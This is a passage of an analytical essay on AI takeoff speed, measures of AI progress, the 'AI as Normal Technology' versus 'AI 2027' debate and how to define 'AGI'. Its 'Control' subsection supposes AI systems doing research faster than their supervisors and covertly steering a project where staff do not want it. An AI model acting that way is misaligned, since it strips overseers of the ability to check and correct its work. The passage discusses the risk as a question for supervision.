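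Christiano argues that because many people are competing to profit from AI, if someone can build a slightly better system, someone probably will. Before anyone builds an AI that is great at improving AI, there should be one that is mediocre at it, and the mediocre one will already be earning money and attracting imitators. He expects sudden jumps mainly in areas where few people are trying to make progress.

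Yudkowsky thinks developers are much worse at finding available improvements. In his view, a crucial idea can go unnoticed until one team tries it, and many abilities may then arrive together. He also expected regulation and inertia to keep weaker AI from changing the economy much. He cited human evolution as a precedent for a jump, since a brain about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, with much the same design, made advanced technology possible. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for the ability to develop technology, so it could stumble on a large improvement, whereas AI companies are deliberately trying to make their systems useful.

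The two men disagree about how thoroughly a competitive industry searches for improvements and about whether human evolution is a good guide to that search, and neither disagreement depends on what "fast" means.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a bet because they expected much the same in the near future. They settled on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave this a probability of at least 16%, and Christiano 8%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard, each solving five of the six problems. Because Yudkowsky had thought this at least twice as likely as Christiano had, an onlooker should roughly double the odds that Yudkowsky's view is the better guide. If no system had succeeded, the odds should have moved towards Christiano by about 10%. But the bet is only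 a weak test of whether progress comes in jumps, because faster steady progress would have produced the same result.

Christiano's view on timing has since changed a lot. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year. If it did, and world output then doubled within a year, that would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's own test, because output has not come close to doubling in the last four years. His estimate doesn't require him to accept Yudkowsky's reasons, since if *r* is well above 1, a series of small improvements can produce the same result nearly as soon as one great discovery.

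Whether recent progress contains a jump depends partly on what one measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration on several measures around 2024, when companies released the first models that reason at length before answering. It cautions that these measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so developers can reward correct ones during training. Progress elsewhere may have been steadier. Someone who expects progress in small steps can also point out that capabilities began improving faster without suddenly jumping to a higher level.

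### Time horizons and pretraining loss

In November 2026, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, reported that the time horizons of AI models were doubling about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold in a year. METR's original estimate, for 2019 to 2025, was a doubling every seven months.

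METR's estimate of how quickly AI time horizons double seems more reliable than its estimates of individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis did not test whether METR had recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

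However, multiplying the horizon by the same factor doesn't always represent the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models had already passed this easy stretch by March 2025, when their horizon reached about an hour. The easy stretch therefore can't explain the recent pace, but the earlier rise in the horizon probably overstated how quickly models were improving.

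METR's update also included work that is harder to grade. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This matters for the feedback model because choosing what to investigate is an essential part of research. If AI gets far better at running experiments but not at choosing them, people will still have to choose them.

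The time horizon doesn't measure *r*. Companies have also been spending more on chips and staff, and an *r* below 1 can produce steady doubling if they keep adding enough outside resources. Showing that AI is speeding itself up would require separating AI's contribution from that of the added chips and staff.

METR's second finding is about pretraining, an earlier stage of development in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. The model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published the loss of OpenAI's models and proposed it as a measure that rival companies could share. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 of the models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by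 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

This is good evidence that something changed at OpenAI, but not that AI caused the change. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues for a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Brockman described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company may then have applied computing power it had previously been unable to use. On this account, the steep line reflects a backlog of improvements and should flatten once the backlog is gone. If AI is now producing the improvements, the line should stay steep or get steeper.

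Some of the shape might come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this. It doubts he is right, but notes that OpenAI tested the models on little text and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into pieces.

Loss also omits much of what makes recent models useful. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores on a capability index as 127 and 149. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart, also differed little in loss, though anyone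 who used both would notice more than a small difference between them.

The two kinds of measurement can also diverge in the other direction. Loss has broken from its earlier trend in 2026, while broad indices of capability have not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing more text before they answer. So if one person says OpenAI's progress jumped in February and another says it didn't, they may be talking about different measures.

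### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as in the year before. METR would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3, and it guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

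Doubling overall progress would require a much larger change in research labour. Cotra (2026) works through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

1. Overall progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve roughly two to three times as fast to double the total.
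2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, and the computing power for experiments doesn't accelerate, labour has to increase by the square of that, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so by now the increase may have to be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold, which agrees well with Cotra's result. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and step 2 depends on a guess about α. If labour mattered more than experiments, a smaller increase would be enough.

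Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks what the assessment implies for each part of the feedback loop. He now thinks gains in AI's ability add much more to research labour than he used to believe. The doubling also counts against the view that computing power is already a tight limit, since progress accelerated while growth in computing power did not. But it doesn't rule out a limit that starts to bind later. In the project with 50 days of waiting, for example, researchers could double their pace and then gain nothing more. He only slightly raises his estimate of how much progress each unit of research brings, and thinks the question "still could go either way".

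In a late-2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation for the doubling. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, after the company started training them to reason, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the industry is not moving four times as fast. So Anthropic may have received the same one-off benefit a year later. METR's researchers saw evidence that outsiders have not, which gives some reason to trust their judgement over a reading of the public figures. But another year of data on Anthropic's models should help to distinguish a one-off benefit from feedback with *r* above 1, provided that the company's supply of chips doesn't change abruptly. A one-off benefit makes every doubling of *A* shorter by the same proportion, whereas feedback with *r* above 1 makes each doubling shorter than the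 last.

Forecasters have already drawn different conclusions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took the assessment to mean that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave that less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They now expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027.

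Ege Erdil, who is more sceptical, debated Kokotajlo in November. Patel, who hosted the debate, found that they agreed about much more than he had expected (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They differed mainly over the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%, but both thought that even the lower figure called for a serious plan. They might not have discovered this if they had argued about "fast takeoff" instead.

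### "AI as Normal Technology" and "AI 2027"

Two groups disagree on the last question, how quickly ability changes the economy. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a company whose AI takes over coding and then AI research, and becomes superintelligent before the end of 2027. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published the same month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did.

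Some of the dispute is over the word "normal". A reader may take it to mean that AI is no more important than the latest phone (normal₁). Narayanan and Kapoor mean that AI is a tool whose effects depend on the people and institutions that adopt it, and that we can keep it under control in familiar ways (normal₂). Electricity was normal₂, and it changed nearly everything. Anyone who objects that AI will matter more than the internet is arguing against the claim that AI is normal₁, which neither side believes.

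In a joint statement later in 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology*, the two groups agreed that AI will be a normal technology until somebody builds what they call "strong AGI", and that strong AGI would not be normal if people built and deployed it in the near future. They also agreed that AI will be at least as important as the internet and that nobody has solved the problem of making AI reliably do what its developers intend. They disagree about how soon people will build and deploy strong AGI.

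The word "AGI" causes a second misunderstanding, that some threshold of ability will produce sudden effects. In *AGI is not a milestone*, also from 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that no such threshold exists. If a company announces AGI, by whatever definition, businesses will still have to develop products, retrain staff and reorganise work before much happens, whereas the explosion of an atomic bomb was unmistakable and had immediate consequences. If we instead define AGI by its effects on the economy, we will recognise it only long afterwards, as with the Industrial Revolution.

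This is persuasive about the economy, but the crucial event in *AI 2027* doesn't require the economy to adopt anything first. That event is the automation of research inside a single company, which already has the chips, writes its own rules and wants to use its AI as soon as possible. If we replace "AGI" with "AI that can do all of a leading company's research", whether it is a milestone depends on whether *r* is above 1 and there is enough computing power. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks has little bearing on that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, similarly distinguishes the time until an AI system has some ability from the time until it affects the physical world.

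| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI soon do nearly all AI research? | Doubtful | Probably, in 2027 |
| How long after AI can do a job will most employers use it? | Often decades | Much less, once superintelligent AI directs the work |
| Can people stay in control of very capable AI? | Yes, with safeguards that organisations can build | Not with present methods |
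| What should governments do first? | Make society more resilient | Slow down or pause the most advanced development |

#### Adoption

Historical evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor here. Factory owners needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Caution adds delay where mistakes are dangerous. Their essay describes a tool for predicting sepsis that performed well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. An employer who has had that experience will reasonably want more evidence than a benchmark score before adopting the next product.

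The AI Futures Project can accept all of these cases and still deny that they apply, because a superintelligent AI could plan the new factories, which electric motors could not do. The disagreement is about whether the delay comes mostly from work that AI could take over, such as redesigning a process, or from people's reluctance to trust AI and permit its use. Researchers could investigate this now by looking at firms that already have capable AI and recording what delays their use of it.

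People often bring the wrong evidence to this question. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel 2026), a reader named Jim dismisses Patel's forecast of superintelligence by 2030 because he uses AI in his job every day and sees no sign of it. Patel agrees that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. Jim's experience supports Narayanan and Kapoor on how useful present models are in ordinary work, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, where the work is mostly programming and the users build the models.

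#### Control

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. They expect many future jobs to consist of supervising AI, using methods that engineers already apply to other risky systems, such as monitoring, limited permissions and fail-safes. *AI 2027* warns of an AI that is better than its supervisors at the work they are meant to check. In its scenario, a company's AI systems do so much of the research that people can no longer follow it.

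Each side can describe the other's fear without using "normal" or "AGI". For example, if a company had a thousand AI systems doing research a hundred times faster than its human staff, could the staff notice the AI deliberately steering the project somewhere they didn't want? Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a sensible company would not let AI work faster than people could supervise it. But that is partly a prediction about how companies behave under competition, and Anthropic's reported acceleration makes the question more urgent than when they wrote.

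#### Policy

In the joint statement, the two groups agree on policy more than one would expect. Both want AI companies to be more open, outside auditors to examine them, and governments to understand the industry better. Both say that people should not put AI in charge of important decisions or critical systems, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad.

Some of the remaining disagreement follows from their forecasts. The AI Futures Project now calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If Narayanan and Kapoor came to believe that AI would replace the best researchers next year, they might support something similar. But they also object to policies that restrict who may develop or possess powerful AI. They think such policies concentrate power in a few companies and leave society more fragile, so they would rather strengthen its defences against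 many possible harms. They could still hold this objection if both sides agreed completely about dates, because it depends on whether one fears a few unaccountable companies more than many careless ones, which measuring *r* will not settle.

The scenario's record does not clearly favor either side. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on its quantitative measures in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues judged that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. *AI as Normal Technology* makes its firmest predictions about how quickly hospitals, banks and factories change the way they work, which these figures don't measure.

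## Which meaning a word ought to have

Two people can keep arguing about a word even after they learn that they mean different things by it. Agüera y Arcas and Bach know the same facts about language models, and each could say which fact matters to the other, but they would probably still disagree about whether to call the models AGI. People in this position may understand each other but each want everyone else to use the word their way.

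### Recommending a meaning by using it

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, describe two cooks, Oscar and Callie, tasting the same chili. Oscar says it's spicy and Callie says it isn't, though they agree about how it tastes. People tend to stop adding spice once everyone calls a dish spicy, so each cook has a reason to want the word used a particular way. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, in which each cook applies the word by their own standard and so recommends that standard to the other. The cooks disagree about whether they ought to call the chili spicy, although neither of them says so explicitly.

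When a newcomer at a party asks what counts as tall in this country, the host might point to a guest and say, "Feynman is tall." Someone who contradicts the host disagrees about how local people use the word, and the two could settle the matter by asking a few locals. Oscar and Callie couldn't settle their dispute that way, because they disagree about how to use a word from now on.

Another example is a radio debate about whether a list of the twentieth century's greatest athletes should include Secretariat, a racehorse. Everyone knew how fast Secretariat ran and which races he won. The speakers probably cared about the word "athlete" because they disagreed about whether a horse deserves that kind of honour. Plunkett and Sundell distinguish what a dispute is about from why people bother to have it. Having to buy a car together can lead a couple to argue about whether Subarus are good cars,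 but the argument is still about Subarus.

These disputes are verbal by Chalmers's definition, but they needn't be *merely* verbal. The United Nations defines torture as inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to punish people or get information from them. The US Justice Department once required pain as severe as that of death, organ failure or permanent damage to the body. Two officials could agree about everything waterboarding does to a prisoner and still have good reason to argue about which definition to use.

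Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, objects that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. The racehorse example seems to support this. People could disagree about honouring horses without using the word "athlete", and they could argue over the word only to keep the list tidy. So it makes sense to ban the word first. If the speakers still disagree about honouring horses, they can argue about that directly.

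In the *Nature* exchange, Quattrociocchi and colleagues argued from history that "AGI" requires a system to set its own goals. Suppose they learned that most people had never meant to require this. If they would then drop the requirement, their dispute with Chen and colleagues is about how people use the word, and a historian could settle it. If they would keep the requirement, they are recommending a meaning and need to give a reason for adopting it. Todd's warning that declaring AGI too early could make people complacent is one such reason.

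People who argue over what a word should mean may be trying to persuade an audience rather than each other. *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2023) lists the intended audience among the ways such disputes vary. When Huang and Marcus argued about Astra, both were probably speaking mainly to investors, officials and the public. A private agreement between them about what each meant would have done little to end the argument.

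### Whether "AGI" is essentially contested

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) thought that some arguments over the proper use of a word never end, and that people can have good reasons to continue them. He gave art, democracy and the Christian tradition as examples. Even after somebody points out that different parties use "democracy" for different purposes, each party goes on claiming that its own use is the proper one, and supports the claim with respectable arguments and evidence.

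He explained the idea with an imaginary sport, a kind of skittles with no scores or judges, in which the games never stop. One team relies on speed, another on accuracy and another on spin, though every bowler needs a little of each. Each team's supporters call their team "the champions" because they believe it plays the game best, and they try to persuade everyone else.

Gallie anticipated the objection that a team playing fast bowling and a team playing straight bowling might only think they are competing for the same title. He answered that they are competing for the same title if all their styles descend from an exemplar, which is a team or a tradition of teams whose play everyone accepts as the way to play. They then disagree only about which features of that play mattered most. *When I say essentially contested concept* (Bowker, 2026) describes the exemplar as a common ancestor that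 each side claims to represent truly.

In *The Dual Character of Essentially Contested Concepts*, Pennanen sets out all seven of Gallie's conditions and notes that most commentators have dropped at least one.

| Gallie's condition | Does "AGI" meet it? |
|---|---|
| The word credits someone with a valued achievement. | Mostly. Companies announce AGI as a success, and many people who fear it would still call it a feat. |
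| The achievement has several parts. | Yes. They include breadth, skill, learning and perhaps autonomy. |
| People can reasonably rank the parts in different orders. | Yes. Chollet puts learning first, and OpenAI's charter puts paid work first. |
| New circumstances can change what counts, in ways that nobody can predict. | Yes. Physical skills were once part of the goal and later dropped out. |
| Each side knows that others dispute its use, and partly understands their criteria. | Yes among specialists, but not always among the public. |
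| All sides accept the authority of an original exemplar. | Doubtful. |
| Competition between the uses helps to preserve or develop what the exemplar achieved. | Unclear, since there may be no exemplar. |

Aguilera Briones also thinks that "AGI" has several of these features, but doesn't decide whether it has an exemplar.

The human mind is the obvious candidate for a standard of general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues, Morris and colleagues, and Chollet all measure machines against people. Both sides of the debate in *Nature* treat human beings as a clear case of general intelligence, though one side gives more weight to breadth and the other to reliability and self-direction.

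But Gallie's contestants try to live up to their exemplar, whereas OpenAI's charter mentions humans only as workers to outperform. A car maker can want to outrun a racehorse without thinking that horses show how to travel. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't mention humans at all. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes human-like intelligence, which works by processes comparable to ours, from human-level intelligence, which achieves comparable results. It suggests that rival definitions may answer different questions that people ask with the same word, which is the critic's complaint about the skittles teams.

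The early texts on AGI don't provide an exemplar either. Chen and colleagues don't treat the term's original meaning as binding, and Gubrud was writing about military technology.

So "AGI" may be essentially contested between the two sides in *Nature* but simply ambiguous between Hendrycks and colleagues, who define it by a cognitive profile, and OpenAI, whose charter defines it by work. Where the word is only ambiguous, giving each side its own term should end the dispute, unless they also want something that only the old word can bring, such as publicity. Continued argument isn't enough to show that a concept is essentially contested, because people also keep arguing when one usage is good for business.

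Even when a concept is essentially contested, people sometimes have to agree on a meaning for a while. Pennanen reports the objection that it makes no sense to enter a contest nobody can win, and points out that Gallie didn't rule out temporary agreement for practical reasons. A temporary agreement is enough for someone who has to write a test or a regulation.

### Carnap's four criteria

Rudolf Carnap recommended replacing a vague everyday concept with a more precise one made for a purpose. He called this explication and gave four criteria for a good replacement. Philosophers now use the broader term *conceptual engineering* for assessing what a word means and revising that meaning to serve a stated purpose better.

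- **Similarity:** it applies to most of the things that people used the old concept for.
- **Exactness:** the rules for applying it are clear.
- **Fruitfulness:** it helps people to state general truths.
- **Simplicity:** it is as simple as the other three criteria allow.

Carnap's example was the everyday concept of fish, which once covered nearly everything that lives in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept, cold-blooded animals with gills. This departed from everyday usage but was more fruitful, because these animals have much more in common with one another than with whales.

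AGI-profile is much more exact than AGI-work, because it comes with a scoring rule, whereas the charter leaves "most" and "humans" undefined. But AGI-work is simpler. Most people understand it when they first hear it, while explaining AGI-profile requires a psychological theory and a set of tests.

Similarity is harder to judge, because the everyday idea of AGI seems to combine having a mind as versatile as a person's with being able to do people's jobs. AGI-profile keeps the first part and AGI-work keeps the second. The imaginary Worker, which outperforms people at most paid work but can't learn, counts as AGI under AGI-work but not under AGI-profile.

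Which sense is more useful depends on what someone wants to find out. GPT-5's score of zero for storing new memories showed researchers what to work on. An economist predicting wages would learn little from GPT-5's total score, and much more from a list of the jobs it could do more cheaply than people.

The criteria can also conflict when someone tries to improve a single definition. Suppose an economist makes AGI-work exact by requiring one system to do, without supervision and at lower cost, the occupations that earned 51% of all American wages in 2025. The definition needs a list of occupations and a rule for jobs that are only partly automated, so it is no longer simple. It also makes the arrival of AGI depend on whether a system can do the last occupation needed to reach 51%, which is nothing like the everyday idea. Carnap would have minded the loss of simplicity least, since he ranked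 simplicity below the other three criteria.

### Changing the subject

In 1963, P. F. Strawson objected that Carnap's method can leave the original question unanswered. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart. Similarly, someone who asks whether AGI has arrived may want to know whether a machine now understands the world as we do, which a score of 100% on ten abilities wouldn't show.

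Whether a new definition of AGI changes the subject depends on why the person asked. A student choosing a career may ask about AGI because she wants to know which jobs will exist in ten years. A definition based on what work AI can do helps her, even if it isn't quite what she had in mind. If she instead wants to know whether AI understands anything, that definition changes the subject, and whoever proposes it ought to say so.

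The worst confusion comes from changing the meaning of a word while keeping conclusions that depended on the old meaning. Suppose an economist uses "AGI" to mean AGI-work and predicts that it will double the rate of economic growth. A company then shows that its model meets the definition of AGI-profile and quotes the prediction to investors. Even if both definitions are good, the company's argument fails because the prediction was about AGI-work.

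### Whether anyone can control a public word

In *Fixing Language* (2018), Herman Cappelen argued that words change meaning through processes that nobody controls or fully understands, but he thought we should keep trying to improve them. The history of "AGI" supports him. Physical skills dropped out of the definition although nobody had the authority to remove them, and three years after Google DeepMind published its levels of AGI, OpenAI's president announced AGI without a definition.

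Deliberate attempts to change a word's meaning sometimes succeed. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto, and textbook publishers followed. But most people accepted the union's authority, and no company had a financial stake in the definition. Nobody has comparable authority over "AGI".

It is more realistic to aim only for agreement on how to use a word in one context. Plunkett and Sundell point out that people can negotiate this without changing the word's standing meaning. A survey, a test or a law can define the word at the start, and newspapers don't need to adopt that definition as long as the people who use the document follow it.

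### Rating the definitions

In June 2026 Aguilera Briones proposed a method for judging how well a definition of AGI can settle public claims that AGI has arrived. The method rates each definition low, partial or high on five questions.

1. **Testability:** could competent people apply the definition and agree on the result?
2. **Breadth:** does it require success in many different areas, fixed in advance, or in conditions the system was not prepared for?
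3. **Autonomy:** does it state clearly whether the system has to act on its own?
4. **Comparison:** does it specify the standard that the system has to reach, such as the performance of a particular group of people?
5. **Stability:** will the definition mean the same thing in a few years, with a record of any changes?

These are the ratings for three families of definition.

| Definition | Testability | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
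|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Matches a well-educated adult on ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The autonomy rating measures how clear a definition is about autonomy, so a definition can get a high rating by stating that no autonomy is needed. The charter uses the phrase "highly autonomous" but gets only a partial rating, because it gives no condition that anyone could check. Aguilera Briones doesn't add up the ratings, since a total would hide the differences that people are arguing about.

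The low ratings in the top row don't count against anyone in particular, because Aguilera Briones put that definition together from phrases that many people use and says that no single person proposed it. The bottom row's "high" for testability may also look better than it should, because it means only that different people can repeat the procedure. Aguilera Briones treats it as an open question whether a memory test designed for humans measures the same thing in a machine.

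The scheme also includes an unrated audit. It records who wrote the definition, who may revise it, who certifies that a system meets it, who gains from the verdict, and whether outsiders can check or appeal that verdict. OpenAI wrote the charter and could gain from either verdict, because announcing AGI may help it raise money and denying AGI may help it avoid regulation. The charter names nobody to certify the result, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed any procedure for revising the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues borrowed a theory that psychologists had developed for other reasons, and the audit found no documented financial interest in the verdict. But they chose the tests, weighted the abilities and did the scoring themselves.

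Having a stake in the verdict doesn't make someone's definition wrong, and the audit isn't based on that assumption. It records facts that the five ratings leave out. ARC Prize, for example, publicly replaced its first test with a harder one and explained why, which is a good way to revise a standard. But nobody can directly compare scores on the two tests, so Aguilera Briones gives Chollet's definition only a partial rating for stability.

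Aguilera Briones has in mind governments that regulate or buy AI using standards written elsewhere. Nineteen Latin American countries produce about 6.6% of world output but receive about 1.12% of global investment in AI. These governments can't write every standard themselves, but they could examine one before adopting it and refuse later revisions that don't suit them.

Aguilera Briones alone devised the criteria, chose the definitions and assigned every rating, and says that independent people still need to apply the scheme. Until they do, nobody knows whether two of them would give the same ratings. The line between "partial" and "low" looks especially open to dispute. For instance, the charter's definition specifies no test, so someone could reasonably call its testability low.

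### Keeping or dropping "AGI"

Better definitions may not be enough. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the field should stop organising itself around AGI. They object to AGI as a goal, but two of their arguments also count against the word.

The familiar term "AGI" creates an illusion of consensus. People agree in words that AGI is the aim, and this keeps them from asking what they want to build. Definitions of AGI can also make choices about values look like technical choices. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) trace this to the word "intelligence". Like "health", it is both descriptive and evaluative, so anyone who defines it has to decide which abilities are worth having. OpenAI's charter, for example, counts only economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues leave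 out physical tasks without explaining why, although making coffee in a stranger's kitchen seems no harder to test than many of the tasks they include.

Both arguments show that people should say what they mean by "AGI", but they could do that without giving up the word. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that Morris and colleagues partly avoid the illusion of consensus by separating the disagreements behind earlier definitions, and they don't rule out a version of the goal that avoids the other problems too. But they reply that the word has cultural associations that no careful definition will remove. Even if a researcher defines AGI as a score, readers will still imagine paradise or catastrophe. This reply is hard to answer if Cappelen is right that nobody has much control over public words.

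The first reason to keep the word is that it names a direction, as "the Bay Area" does for Irving's driver. This reason is weaker than it was in 2015, because people now want to know which boundaries AI systems have passed.

Most people understand "AGI" at least roughly. This helps when somebody has only a minute to explain why AI might matter. It helps less when a decision depends on the details, because a listener who roughly understands a word may see no need to ask what it means.

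Proposed substitutes have not displaced "AGI". In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar suggested "artificial capable intelligence" for AI that could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months, but when OpenAI released Astra, the public argument was about whether it was AGI. An equally broad substitute might not help much, since people disagree about "human-level AI" in much the same way. OpenAI has also promised that AGI will benefit everyone, and critics who refused to use the word would find it harder to ask whether the company had kept its promise.

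It therefore seems reasonable to keep "AGI" as a loose name for what many laboratories are trying to build, and to replace it with a specific claim whenever someone has to check whether something has happened. The right claim depends on its purpose. Aguilera Briones mentions three purposes besides settling public claims. People who want only a shared vocabulary can tolerate a vague definition, while forecasters need one tied to trends they can measure. A definition that triggers safety precautions should err on the side of applying too early, because a false alarm may do much less harm than a missed warning. A company that stood to lose money when somebody declared AGI would want a definition that errs on the side of applying too late.

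## Definitions for forecasting

In spring 2026, the median expert on one large forecasting panel expected AGI in 2050. In November, the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every task would exist before 2028. These forecasters may be predicting different events, or they may disagree about the same one. If one group of people gives very different dates when the wording changes, definitions probably account for much of the spread. Something else must explain any large differences among people who share a definition.

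### The same researchers, two wordings

In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in one of six leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked when AI could outperform people at everything, wording the question in two ways for different random groups.

- 1,714 people forecast "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
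- 774 people forecast "full automation of labor", which exists "when for any occupation, machines could be built to carry out the task" to a higher standard and at a lower cost than people.

Grace and colleagues told both groups to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt, and to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50% in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations.

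The survey's forecast for full automation of labor was 69 years later than its forecast for high-level machine intelligence. This is surprising, because machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so full automation of labor should come no later. The definition of high-level machine intelligence covers every task, including the work of coordinating other tasks, such as a surgeon's decisions about what to do first and how to combine the results.

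*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) finds the gap in the individual answers too, so averaging the curves doesn't fully explain it. Among people who estimated the probability of a milestone within 20 years, the median answer was 30% for all tasks and 2% for all occupations. Respondents were randomly assigned to one question or the other, so the two groups probably didn't hold different views about AI. The gap looks like a framing effect, in which people respond differently to questions that mean nearly the same thing.

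Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the gap, but they mention several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations had already estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. Some people may also have pictured physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, or ignored the instruction about adoption. Asking about occupations without the preceding questions would help separate these explanations.

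The gap also appeared in the earlier surveys in the series. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 figures, including a forecast that full automation of labor was 122 years away.

| Survey | Even odds for all tasks | Even odds for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2138 | About 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

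Even the form of the answer affected forecasts. In 2023, people who named the year by which all tasks had a 50% chance of being automatable chose dates about 17 years away. When people instead gave probabilities for fixed years, their answers implied a date about 34 years away. Both groups read the same definition, so a difference of definition can't explain the gap.

Adamczewski suggests that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable", not merely divided. He prefers to combine the results from the two wordings, which gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This makes it harder to choose the date one likes. Of seven articles he found that cited either result, six gave only the date for tasks and one gave both dates.

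Forecast dates can also be reported with the wrong definition. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) rightly warn that definitions explain part of the disagreement about AGI. But when they describe the 69-year gap, they attach the 2047 date to AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. That wording comes from a different survey and sets a much lower standard than doing every task better and more cheaply.

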